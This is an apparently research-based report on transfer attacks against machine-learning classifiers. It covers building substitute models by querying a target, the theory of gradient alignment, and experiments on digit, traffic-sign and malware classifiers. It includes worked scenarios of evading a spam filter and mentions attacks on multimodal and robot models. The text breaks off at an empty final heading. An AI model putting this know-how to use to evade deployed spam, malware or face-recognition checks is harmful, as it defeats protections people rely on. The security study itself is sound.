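# Transfer attacks after an attacker has approximated a model's decision boundary

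## What a transfer attack is and what it means to approximate a decision boundary

A transfer attack makes a machine-learning model err without access to its internals. The attacker finds inputs that fool a second model, which they own and can inspect, and submits those inputs to the target model. This often works because models that do the same job tend to share mistakes, even when different people trained them on different data. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a keynote lecture on machine-learning security, Goodfellow (2018) says that Christian Szegedy and others first observed this in a 2013 paper, and that the mistakes often carry over between entirely different kinds of learning algorithm.

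Transfer attacks matter most for services that keep a model on their own servers and give out only its answers. A company that runs a spam filter, a malware detector or a face-recognition login does not publish the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, but a transfer attack can work without them.

The model under attack is the target, and the attacker's own model is the substitute (security papers also call it a surrogate, proxy or shadow model). The attacker uses the substitute to make inputs that fool it, and the transfer rate is the share of those inputs that also fool the target. This report is about whether that rate rises as the substitute comes to resemble the target more, and what a defender should do if it does.

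### Classifiers, boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as an email or a photograph, and returns a label. Most classifiers compute a score for each possible label and return the label with the highest score. If each possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per measured feature, the labels divide that space into regions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label switches. An attacker fools a classifier by moving an input across this boundary without changing its true label.

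An input that does so is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, who coined the term, notes that researchers have never agreed on a definition, and he prefers a broad one that covers any input designed to cause a mistake. Work on transfer mostly uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker starts from an ordinary input x and adds a small change δ. The size of δ, measured by a chosen distance metric, can be at most ε, the perturbation size. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is usually harder. For example, to get through a door secured by face recognition, an intruder must be misidentified as someone who is allowed in.

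The standard way to find δ uses the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which each input feature should move to make the model's error grow fastest. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, give the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is for the true label y. The method shifts every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many small steps of the same kind. All of these attacks need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires knowing the model's parameters.

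Attackers who have that knowledge work in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, they know little or nothing about the model except, at most, the answers it returns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses these definitions in its official terminology and calls everything in between grey-box. Researchers use "black box" loosely, as Goodfellow complains. This matters here because some let the attacker query the target and others do not. Kurakin and colleagues call these two cases black box "with probing" and "without probing".

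### The two steps of the attack

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, describe an attacker who sees only the target's labels, and they tried the method on models hosted by commercial services. To build a substitute model, the attacker collects a small set of inputs (for a reader of handwritten digits, ten images of each digit), has the target label them, and trains the substitute on those labels. The attacker then makes a new input from each old one by moving it a fixed distance in the direction in which the substitute's output changes, has the target label the new inputs, and trains again. Each round doubles the collection and adds inputs where the output is changing, which is where the attacker needs more labels to trace the boundary. Papernot and colleagues stress that they designed the procedure to approximate the target's boundary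 with few queries, not to maximise the substitute's accuracy. Finally, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the results to the target.

A spammer who wants to get past a commercial filter might send test messages to an account behind it and note which ones reach the inbox. They could then train their own filter on these results, reword an advertisement until that filter passes it, and only then send it out. Something close to the copying stage of this attack has happened. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a public register of software vulnerabilities, anyone could collect the scores that the security company Proofpoint left in email headers and build a "copy-cat" model from them. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) points out that the affected engine commonly runs alongside a second scoring service, so a copy of the engine would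 not reproduce everything that determines how a message is handled.

### Three degrees of copying

"A copy of the model" can mean several things. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three goals, in rising order of difficulty:

- Task accuracy: the copy gives the correct label as often as possible. It need not agree with the target where the target is wrong.
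- Fidelity: the copy gives the same label as the target, right or wrong, on as large a share as possible of inputs drawn from a stated distribution.
- Functional equivalence: the copy gives the target's output on every possible input.

Jagielski and colleagues illustrate the difference with three lines drawn through a scatter of points, and a spam filter with two features can illustrate it too. Suppose the filter counts links and sales words and flags any message where the two counts total more than 10. On a chart with links along the bottom and sales words up the side, its decision boundary is a straight line from 10 on one axis to 10 on the other. Personal emails have around 2 links and 2 sales words, spam has around 8 of each, and the filter classifies both correctly. One legitimate newsletter has 4 links and 7 sales words, so the filter wrongly flags it.

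One copy ignores sales words and flags any message with more than 5 links, so its boundary is a vertical line. It labels every message on the chart correctly, including the newsletter, which the target mislabels. This copy is therefore more accurate than the target but disagrees with it about the newsletter. Another copy ignores links and flags any message with more than 5 sales words, so its boundary is a horizontal line. Its fidelity on this collection is perfect because it gives every message the same label as the target, including the wrong label for the newsletter.

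Both copies mislead a spammer who wants to change as little as possible. If a message has 8 links and 8 sales words, the links-only copy stops flagging it once the spammer cuts three links, and the words-only copy stops once they cut three sales words. Either edit leaves a total of 13, so the target still flags the message. A spammer who knew the slanting line itself would know to cut six items, in any combination of links and sales words.

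The collection constrains the boundary only where there are messages. Between them, a copy's boundary can run almost anywhere, and real inputs leave far more room than two axes do. For example, the photographs in one of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments have 150,528 input values each. For the same reason, a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows the distribution of inputs it was measured on. Jagielski and colleagues remark that an attacker planning adversarial examples would care about agreement on perturbed inputs, whereas researchers naturally measure fidelity on ordinary ones.

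The chart also shows that if the spammer cuts all eight links, the total drops to 8 and the message gets through, even though the links-only copy was inaccurate. A larger change can make up for a worse copy, so transfer rates are weak evidence of which substitute was closer to the target model when the attacks use different perturbation sizes.

Recovering the target's exact parameters is a stricter goal than functional equivalence, and an attacker can't be sure of achieving it from the model's outputs alone. In the common type of network that Jagielski and colleagues study, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves every output unchanged. The attacker doesn't need the exact parameters, because two models with identical outputs everywhere have the same decision boundary and the same adversarial examples.

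### Routes to a close substitute

An attacker can build a close substitute for the target model in four ways. They can query the target and use its answers as training labels, a technique the non-profit MITRE lists as *Train Proxy via Replication* in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They can train the substitute on data similar to the target's training data. If the target's developers adapted a public base model, as the makers of many image classifiers and language systems do, the attacker can start from the same one. For some small networks, the attacker can calculate the target's parameters from its answers.

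Which of these is open depends on what the attacker can get hold of. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them along four axes:

- Query access: the attacker can question the target before the final attempt, or cannot.
- Feedback: the target returns only a label, or scores for the few likeliest labels, or scores for all of them.
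- Quality of the attacker's starting data: no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the distribution behind the target's training data.
- Quantity of that data: enough to train a decent model, or too little.

They treat public pretrained models as a further, secondary axis, because someone who downloads a model trained on data like the target's benefits from that data without having any of it.

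The attacks in the survey cluster in a few places. The most heavily studied case is an attacker who cannot query but whose data, or whose downloaded model, matches the target's training distribution completely. Suya and colleagues found almost nothing on attackers with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, which they consider perhaps the most relevant case in practice, and only one earlier attack built for services that return a few top scores, though many real services do just that. Many published transfer rates therefore describe an attacker with better data than most attackers of a private service would have. (Suya and colleagues also reserve "transfer attack" for attackers who never query. Here the term covers a substitute built by any route.)

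### What the attacker gains from a private copy

Besides raising the transfer rate, the copy provides gradients, which the target does not expose. The attacker can also compare methods, discard weak candidates and keep the strongest on their own computer, where any number of attempts can fail without risk. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* lists checking an attack without touching the target as a separate purpose of such models.

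The target may receive only one input during the attack. An attacker who trained the substitute on the target's answers had to query the target first, but those queries can come weeks earlier and need not include the input used in the attack. An attacker who relied on similar data or a public base model may never have queried the target before the attack.

The attacker also has to build the copy only once, as Kurakin and colleagues observe, and can then reuse it to make each new adversarial example, which takes only computation.

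All this is worth as much as the copy is. A thousand rehearsals on a poor substitute measure success against the poor substitute.

An attacker who can query the target can also search for adversarial examples on it directly, without a substitute. NIST describes two families of such attacks. Score-based attacks use the confidence scores that the target returns to estimate the gradient or to search in some other way. Decision-based attacks get only labels. The earliest of them walks at random along the boundary, keeping the steps that still leave the input misclassified. Both families get feedback from the target's real boundary, so their success doesn't depend on how closely a substitute matches it. However, they need a series of queries for every input, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent techniques according to NIST, and an operator may notice these queries while the attack is under way.

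Training a substitute saves queries only if the attacker has enough inputs to use it on. Suppose a direct attack needs 1,000 queries per success and a substitute takes 10,000 queries to train. If every example transferred, the two methods would use the same number of queries at ten inputs. If only half transferred, the attacker would need twenty inputs to get the same ten successes. A spammer with a thousand messages therefore has good reason to train a substitute, but somebody who wants to get one image past one filter has little reason to. Suya and colleagues also describe hybrid attacks, which use a substitute to find a good starting point and then refine it on the target, or use the target's answers to improve the substitute.

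### The claim to be tested

In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow argued for training a substitute to mimic the target. An attacker who trains a substitute on their own data "relies somewhat on luck", he wrote, because the transfer rate is not perfect. If the substitute is trained to mimic the target, the transfer rate improves as it learns the target's boundary more accurately, so the attacker can "invest effort and resources to boost the success rate of the attack". His argument asserts both that a closer copy raises the transfer rate and that the improvement can justify the queries and computing time needed to get one.

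Kurakin and colleagues similarly write that probing systematically drives the two models towards high transfer, and Jagielski and colleagues write that fidelity makes more adversarial examples transfer. These claims are hardly independent, since Goodfellow co-authored both the 2016 attack paper and the competition report, and Kurakin and Papernot both worked on the extraction paper. In all three papers, the claim is a passing remark, with no accompanying measurement of how transfer varies with the closeness of the two models.

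Goodfellow's own lecture also includes a result that doesn't fit well with the word "luck". It presents a 2016 experiment by Liu and others, who made untargeted adversarial images against four image classifiers at once and then tested them on a fifth. The fifth classifier labelled at most 6% of the images correctly, even though they were made without using or querying it. An attacker without query access can evidently put in effort too, by training or downloading more models. An attack that uses a close copy of the target therefore has to be compared with an attack that uses several other models, as well as with one that uses a single unrelated substitute the attacker happened to pick.

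## What the mathematics says about closeness and transfer

A short calculation supports Goodfellow's claim that attacks transfer better from a closer copy, at least while the change to the input is small. Demontis, Melis and colleagues did this calculation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) for an attacker who trains a substitute on data like the target's and never queries the target. The calculation does not depend on how the attacker obtained the substitute, so it also covers a copy trained on the target's answers.

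### How much a transfer attack raises the target's loss

Demontis and colleagues measure how well an attack transfers by the target's loss J on the changed input x + δ. Let g be the gradient of that loss at x. Over a short enough distance a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · g

The attacker wants δ · g to be large but can't see g. They can compute h, the gradient of the substitute's loss at x, and under the same approximation the change that raises the substitute's loss most puts the whole budget along h. If ε limits the ordinary straight-line length of the change, this gives

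δ = ε · h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. With this δ, the target's loss rises by

δ · g = ε · (h · g) / ‖h‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the substitute's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the gradients point the same way, as they do when the substitute is the target itself. White-box access therefore gives the upper bound, ε · ‖g‖, and the cosine is the fraction of it that a transfer attack keeps.

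Demontis and colleagues explain transfer with three quantities. One is ‖g‖, the size of the target's gradient, which limits the damage no matter which substitute the attacker uses. Another is the gradient alignment, cos θ. It is the only one of the three that compares the two models, so a copy's closeness to the target affects transfer through this quantity.

The last is the variability of the substitute's loss, which doesn't appear in the formula. It is the variance of that loss at a given point when the attacker retrains the substitute on fresh samples from the same distribution. Real attacks climb the substitute's loss in many small steps until they reach a peak. If retraining would move the peaks, the one the attacker reached probably depends on the particular training set, and the target is unlikely to have a peak in the same place.

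Gradient sizes are hard to compare between models, partly because they depend on the scale of the scores. If a developer multiplies all of a classifier's scores by ten, the gradients of those scores also grow tenfold, but the decision boundary doesn't move. In Demontis and colleagues' tests, the classifier with the largest gradients wasn't the most vulnerable, and they advise comparing sizes only within one learning algorithm. Vulnerability depends on the distance to the boundary, which is how far the score has to fall divided by how fast it falls.

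The formula also depends on how ε measures the size of a perturbation. If ε limits the change to each feature, as in the fast gradient sign method, the attacker uses only the signs of h. The target's loss then rises by ε times a sum over the entries of g, which adds an entry's absolute value where g and h agree in sign and subtracts it where they disagree.

The spam filter described earlier, which flags a message if its links and sales words total more than 10, shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. For a message with eight of each, the shortest straight-line route past the filter is to cut three links and three sales words, a change of length 4.24. An attacker following a copy that counts only links would cut links alone, and would need to cut six. The ratio of the two lengths, 0.71, is the cosine between the two models. But if distance is the number of items deleted, both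 routes have length six, so the links-only copy gives a direction as good as any and is wrong only about how many links to cut.

### Two straight boundaries

For a linear classifier, which adds up the features with fixed weights, the approximation is exact because the boundary is flat and the gradient of the score is the same everywhere. Suppose an input lies at distance 1 from the target's boundary and the attacker moves it along the substitute's gradient, which is at an angle θ to the target's gradient. Each unit of movement brings the input only cos θ closer to the target's boundary, so the attacker must move it a distance of 1/cos θ to reach the boundary.

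| Cosine between the gradients | Change needed to fool the target |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 1 (perfect copy) | 1 |

Most of the gain comes early. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 saves the attacker 3 units, while going from 0.9 to a perfect copy saves only 0.11, so an attacker who pays for queries may sensibly stop well short of an exact copy.

The effect on the transfer rate depends on the attack's budget, ε. The attack fools the target on every input that lies within ε · cos θ of the target's boundary. If the inputs' distances from the boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and ε is 2, a perfect copy lets the attacker fool the target on all of them, a cosine of 0.9 on 90%, and a cosine of 0.5 on half. If ε is 4, a cosine of 0.5 is already enough to fool the target on all of them, so a closer copy can't raise the transfer rate.

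### Agreement on the data does not align the gradients

The calculation links transfer to the angle between the models' gradients, whereas fidelity counts matching labels. A small example shows that perfect fidelity on the data doesn't guarantee a small angle. The data are two points, (1, 0) with a positive label and (−1, 0) with a negative one. The target has weights (1, 0), so its score is the first feature, and the substitute has weights (1, 3). Both models score the points 1 and −1, so their fidelity on the data is perfect, and even an attacker who saw the target's exact scores on these points would find no difference.

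Yet the cosine between the two models' weights is only 1/√10, or 0.316. Starting from (1, 0), a change of size 0.316 moves the input to (0.9, −0.3), which is on the substitute's boundary, so any further change in that direction flips the substitute's classification. The target's score at that point is still 0.9, and reaching the target's boundary in the same direction takes a change of 3.16, ten times as large. If the substitute's second weight were 30 or 300, the two models would still agree perfectly on the data, but the cosine would be even closer to zero.

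This happens because the data never vary in the second feature, so the attacker can't learn from labels or scores how the target weighs it. One query off the line, at (0.9, −0.4), would help. The substitute predicts a negative label there and the target returns a positive one, so the attacker learns that the substitute's second weight is too large. Papernot and colleagues' method adds inputs in each round for this purpose. Queries drawn only from ordinary data can raise measured fidelity to 100% without aligning the two models' gradients.

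### Shared directions and the gap between boundaries

The data does not require the substitute's second weight, and models trained in the usual way on the same task may differ less. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how much real decision boundaries have in common, using small models for handwritten digits and Android malware.

The number of independent directions in which an attacker can push an input over the boundary depends on how far the attacker may move it. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can all have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d, a perturbation of size ε reaches it only when its direction has a cosine of at least d/ε with the gradient, so about (ε/d)² perpendicular directions work. An attacker who may move the input five times the distance to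 the boundary therefore has 25 such directions, each with a cosine of 0.2.

Tramèr and colleagues then looked for such directions on two fully connected networks that read digits. They set ε to 5, a large change equivalent to shifting each of an image's 784 pixels by about 18% of its range. On average, they found 44.28 perpendicular directions per image that fooled the substitute network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to length 5, fooled the substitute 99% of the time and the target 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, the usual type for images, only 2.24 of the 15.18 directions that fooled the substitute also fooled the target, although random combinations still fooled the target 63% of the time.

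An attacker can succeed without matching the target's gradient, as long as the perturbed input lands in a region that both models misclassify. For a flat boundary, the number of dimensions in that region grows with the square of the perturbation limit ε.

Tramèr and colleagues also compared the models' boundaries. From each test input, they moved in a straight line until each of two models changed its label, and took the difference between the two distances as the gap between the boundaries. They did this towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest input of another class, and in a random direction. For most pairs of models, the gap was smaller than the distance from the input to the boundary. The exception was when the substitute was a support vector machine, which had much larger gaps in the adversarial direction. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to how their implementation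 handled multiple classes.

For a pair of neural networks, the substitute's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction, and the target's boundary was 0.32 from the substitute's. The attacker therefore needed a perturbation of about 1.96. A perfect copy of the target would reduce this by at most 0.32, which would determine whether an attacker limited to 1.8 succeeds but make no difference to one allowed 5. These distances are averages along single lines from digit images, so they don't measure how far apart the two boundaries are elsewhere.

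Part of the resemblance comes from the data. To tell 3s from 7s, a model has to rely on features that differ between the two digits. An attacker can target those features without a substitute model by shifting an image along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a shift fools a model with non-zero probability under two conditions. The weights of the model's last layer must roughly align with the difference between the classes, and the earlier layers must largely preserve the direction of the shift. With a shift of size 4, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network, which doesn't meet the second condition. A transfer rate obtained with a close copy therefore includes some errors that an attacker could have caused using only the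 average image of each class.

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that for any set of linear classifiers that separate the same data, some directions fool many of the classifiers at once. They extend the result to two-layer networks and show that adversarial directions for these networks carry over to linear classifiers, but the reverse need not hold. The choice between two substitute models can therefore matter even when both are accurate.

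### A case in which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues also built a task on which two accurate models are both vulnerable to adversarial examples but share none. They trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The sign of their product now identifies the digit, but a linear model can't compute a product. The linear model kept using the digit's shape, while the quadratic model relied on the two pixels. Ordinary adversarial changes fooled only the linear model, and altering the signs of the two pixels fooled only the quadratic one.

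More queries wouldn't help an attacker who kept using a linear substitute here, because no choice of weights reproduces the target's behavior. The example offers no protection against an attacker with a better copy. Tramèr and colleagues note in a footnote that if an attacker approximates the target closely enough, any model vulnerable to white-box attacks is open to attack again.

### Upper and lower bounds on transfer

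The formula for the rise in loss is an approximation for a single input. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, wanted guarantees on the probability of transfer and derived a floor and a ceiling. They count a targeted attack as transferring only if both models label the original input correctly and both give the attacker's chosen label to the changed one. Both bounds assume that each model's loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance anywhere in the input space. With S for the substitute and T for the target, the floor is

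P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_S + η_T) − [ε(1 + α) + c_S(1 − α)] / (ε + c_T) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε + c_T)] · √(2 − 2·cos_min)

Here α is the probability that the attack fails on the substitute, and η_S and η_T are the models' error rates on ordinary inputs. The term cos_min is the lowest cosine between the two gradients over all inputs and labels. The quantities c_S and c_T measure how much the attack changes each model's loss relative to the size of its gradient, with an allowance for curvature. The value is the largest over all inputs for c_S and the smallest for c_T.

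If everything else stays fixed, this lower bound has the form C − k·√(1 − cos_min), so greater similarity raises it. Yang and colleagues treat C and k as positive, but C can't be positive for a perfect copy. In that case cos_min is 1 and the last term vanishes, while c_S and c_T describe the same model. Because one is a maximum and the other a minimum, the third term is at least as large as the first. The lower bound on the probability of transfer is therefore zero or negative, even though every attack that works on the copy also works on the target. The formula shows the direction of similarity's effect, but it can't be used to calculate how much a good copy helps an attacker.

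The ceiling adds the assumption that no gradient is longer than B:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_S + ξ_T) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + cos_max)/2)) − βε²]

The numerator adds the two models' average losses on ordinary data, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's label on any unchanged input, and cos_max is the highest cosine between the gradients. The square root measures how closely a single direction can align with both gradients. The best direction for attacking both models lies halfway between their gradients, and its cosine with each is √((1 + cos θ)/2), where θ is the angle between the gradients. The larger this angle is, the less any one change can affect both models.

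The ceiling holds only if its denominator is positive. This requires a small ε and an ℓ_min computed without inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, because a well-trained model has a loss near zero on those inputs.

Yang and colleagues stress that perpendicular gradients don't prevent transfer by themselves. Two fine staircases can climb the same diagonal so that one runs level wherever the other runs upright. As decision boundaries, they are perpendicular almost everywhere but never more than about a step apart, so a change much longer than a step that crosses one also crosses the other. Smoothness rules out such shapes, so a defender who wants low transfer needs models that are both smooth and different. The example also shows that a low cosine between gradients at one point doesn't prove that a copy is poor.

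Many networks aren't β-smooth. Those built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, have gradients that can change abruptly where a unit's input crosses zero. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) replace β with the greatest curvature on the data, which is never larger than β and which a researcher can estimate. But the approximation's error depends on the curvature all the way to the changed input, and that input usually lies off the data. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also dispute Demontis and colleagues' advice that attackers should prefer smoother substitutes. Some ways of making a substitute smoother turn its gradients away from the target's, which can hurt transfer more than the added smoothness helps.

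Newer guarantees rely on similar assumptions. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), on models that take both images and text, proves that one way of matching image regions on the substitute works better against the target than another. The proof assumes that the target's gradient changes at a limited rate, and it covers a single step of the attack.

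### Where the linear approximation breaks down

White-box access sets an upper bound on the damage a transfer attack can do only while the straight-line approximation holds. Demontis and colleagues expect it to hold for small changes, or for larger ones if the model is close to linear. In their tests of poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, some substitutes did more damage than a white-box attack on the target, and they cite earlier work with the same result for adversarial examples. They attribute this to smoother substitutes, which can lead the attacker past small peaks in the loss where a direct attack would get stuck. An exact copy has the same small peaks as the target, so it isn't always the best substitute.

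The formula also fails under gradient masking, which flattens a model's gradients but leaves its boundary as near the data as before. When ‖g‖ is close to zero, the predicted damage is too. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network trained on adversarial examples. The gap between its boundary and an undefended substitute's averaged 0.63, up from 0.32, so an attacker needed a perturbation of roughly 2.27 instead of 1.96.

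The gradient at the original input may also be a poor guide to where a long attack ends up. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) tested attacks on ImageNet photographs that randomly resize the image at each step, a common way to improve transfer. Agreement in gradient signs at the unchanged image did not predict which images' outcomes the resizing would flip for any of the eight pairs of substitute and target. The result changed when the researchers recorded the agreement at every step of the attack, so the problem may be measuring at only one point.

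*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (October 2026) reports a sharper mismatch between gradient alignment and transfer, for classifiers of radar signals. Of two attack methods run on the same substitute, the one whose gradients were better aligned with the targets' transferred less well. Alignment therefore can't predict transfer rates across methods. The result doesn't contradict the prediction that a better-aligned substitute helps a given attack, because both attacks used the same substitute. By contrast, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that among classifiers trained to resist attack, similar sensitivity to adversarial changes accompanied high transfer.

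Doubts about the linear picture predate these papers. In 2015, Goodfellow and others suggested that adversarial changes transfer because they line up with the models' weights. According to the literature review in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), later researchers found that this doesn't hold for models trained on ImageNet.

### Closeness across a whole neighbourhood

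Some recent theory compares the models over all the inputs the attacker can reach, rather than using gradients at a single point. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds how much worse an example built to fool a range of substitutes can do on the targets. The bound uses a term that measures the discrepancy between the substitutes and the targets on adversarial inputs. This fits the two-point example above, where the discrepancy is zero on the data and large a short distance from it.

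Closeness can also be measured between the networks' internal features. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which studies models that steer robots from camera images and instructions, assumes that the target's features are roughly a linear transformation of the substitute's, so the two need not match feature by feature. If an attack shifts the substitute's features by some amount, the target's features must then shift by at least that amount times the transformation's smallest stretch factor, minus an error term. This guarantees only a minimum size for the shift, and the robot may still act correctly after a large one.

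The simplest condition for transfer requires neither gradients nor smoothness. Suppose that at some input the copy's score for every label is within t of the target's, and the copy's top score exceeds its second-highest by more than 2t. Then both models give the same label. If the copy misclassifies an adversarial example by that margin, the target must misclassify it too, provided the copy's scores are within t of the target's at the adversarial example itself.

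*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) bases an attack on this condition. The attacker trains a copy on the target's scores, finds an adversarial example on the copy near one chosen input, and submits it to the target. If it fails, the attacker adds the failed input and the target's answer to the training data and retrains the copy, which makes the repair needed in the two-point example. The attacker then tries again.

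Lukyanov and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds after a finite number of rounds if the copy always fits every queried point closely, the difference between the two models never changes faster than some fixed rate, and the attacker finds an adversarial example on the copy in every round. Under these conditions, the copy is accurate within a certain radius of each queried point. Every new failure must therefore lie outside the radius of all the earlier ones, and only a finite number of failures can fit in the neighbourhood. That number can grow exponentially with the number of input features, and an image has thousands of features. The proof does not establish how many queries an attacker should expect to need.

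## Experiments that measure transfer as the substitute changes

The most direct test of Goodfellow's claim would keep the target, the attack and ε fixed, bring the substitute closer to the target in steps, and measure the transfer rate at each step. Papernot and colleagues came close to this when they tuned their attack on a digit classifier they had trained themselves. Most later experiments compare finished substitutes that differ in training data, learning method or the queries used to build them.

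### Extra rounds of queries

The target was a convolutional network trained on MNIST, small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Papernot and colleagues used the target to label 150 other MNIST images and trained a substitute on the results. They then refined the substitute in the rounds of queries described earlier, making each new image by shifting every pixel of an old one by 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They had also tried querying the target with random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from the labels, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit.

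When the attacker could change the images only moderately (ε up to 0.3), extra rounds raised the transfer rate by 3 to 9 percentage points. For ε of 0.4 or more, they lowered it by less than 1 point. The calculation for straight boundaries predicts something similar, since a large enough change crosses the target's boundary even in a poor direction. But it doesn't explain why more queries didn't help with the roughly one quarter of images that still failed to fool the target at an ε of 0.4. The comparison covers only one substitute, which had the same arrangement of layers as the target.

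Papernot and colleagues tested how much that arrangement matters by training eight more substitutes, each from 150 images with six rounds, and varying the number, type and size of the layers. At an ε of 0.4, transfer rates for the nine substitutes ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The substitute with the target's own design had the highest rate. The three lowest rates, all under 55%, came from networks without convolutional layers. Convolutional layers apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. The other five rates fell between 61.17% and 65.95%.

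Papernot and colleagues conclude that the choice of architecture has a limited effect. That is fair for an attacker who knows that the target takes images as input, because they would choose a convolutional network anyway. But transfer was nearly ten points higher with a substitute that shared the target's exact design than with the next best substitute.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of closeness

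Papernot and colleagues also attacked a network that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Two of their substitutes started from 1,000 images and reached 71.42% accuracy, while a third started from 500 and reached 60.12%. At an ε of 0.3, between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples transferred, and the least accurate substitute did at least as well as the other two. They conclude that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated.

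Three substitutes are too few to establish that, and the published figures for the nine substitutes in the digit experiment suggest the opposite, with a correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and transfer. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the extremes. The substitute with the target's design has the highest value on both measures, and the three without convolutional layers have the lowest on both. Among the remaining five, the more accurate ones transferred slightly less well. An attacker can therefore use accuracy to detect an unsuitable kind of network, but it is little help in choosing between reasonable ones.

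A change to the query method shows more clearly that the transfer rate can fall while the substitute's accuracy changes little. When Papernot and colleagues shifted pixels by 0.3 in each round instead of 0.1, the substitute's accuracy changed by no more than 3%, but the transfer rate at an ε of 0.25 fell from 22.35% to 10.82%. At an ε of 0.5, the rate fell much less, from 85.22% to 82.07%.

Measuring a substitute's fidelity instead of its accuracy on the same images changes the score little if the target is nearly always right. The two scores can differ only on images the target misclassifies, so for a target that is 98% accurate they differ by at most 2 percentage points. Neither score includes the altered images that the attacker will submit.

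Papernot and colleagues counted how often the substitute's loss gradient had the same sign as the target's at each pixel, over 10,000 test images. Agreement grew around the centre of the image, where the digit is, over successive rounds of substitute training. Substitutes with lower transfer rates also had fewer pixels where the signs usually agreed.

They presented these results as plots and did not report a correlation. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the signs were independent for each of the nine substitutes. But the test statistic was lowest (61,403) for the substitute that transferred best and highest (88,813) for one with a middling transfer rate, so the test shows a resemblance but does not rank the substitutes by it.

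### Alignment between separately trained models

Demontis and colleagues measured gradient alignment on substitutes trained without querying the target. In one task, the models classified handwritten digits as 8s or 9s. The researchers trained each target on 5,900 MNIST images and each substitute on 5,900 different ones, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits of the data. They used six learning algorithms, including linear classifiers, neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of multiple decision trees.

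The researchers used each algorithm to train a complex model and a simple one of similar accuracy. For most algorithms, they made the simple model by strengthening regularization, a training penalty that discourages large weights. For random forests, they limited the depth of the trees instead.

The other task was detecting Android malware in Drebin, a collection of around 120,000 legitimate apps and 5,000 malicious ones. The input to the models was a list of yes-or-no features for each app, such as whether it requests a given permission. The attack could add up to 30 features but not remove any, because removing one might stop the malware from working.

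On the digits, better-aligned pairs of models had more similar adversarial changes. The transfer attack also did a larger share of the damage that a white-box attack on the target would have done, and the cosine is supposed to predict this share. Both correlations were statistically significant, and the malware results agreed. This is good evidence that alignment correlates with transfer across many kinds of model. However, Demontis and colleagues varied alignment by pairing different algorithms, so they didn't measure how much an attacker gains from querying the target more.

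Demontis and colleagues found that simple models made better substitutes on average. The difference was statistically significant on both tasks for all five algorithms they could attack with gradients, which excludes random forests. On the digits, the difference was clearest at medium perturbation sizes and persisted when the substitutes were trained on only a fifth of the images.

Their explanation is that a simple model's loss varies less with the training set, so an attack is less likely to stop at a peak that the target lacks. The simple models' gradients were also better aligned with the targets' on average. However, fooling a simple substitute takes a larger perturbation, which makes the attacker's changes more visible.

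A closer substitute no longer meant better transfer when the target was a random forest. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel's brightness was above 0.002, and the attack made it misclassify an image by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes almost every pixel slightly is likely to cross a threshold like this in each tree, whichever substitute produced it. Random forests resisted the malware attack much better because it changed only a few features. A high transfer rate can therefore result from a fragile target, not only from a close substitute.

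### Smoothness and similarity

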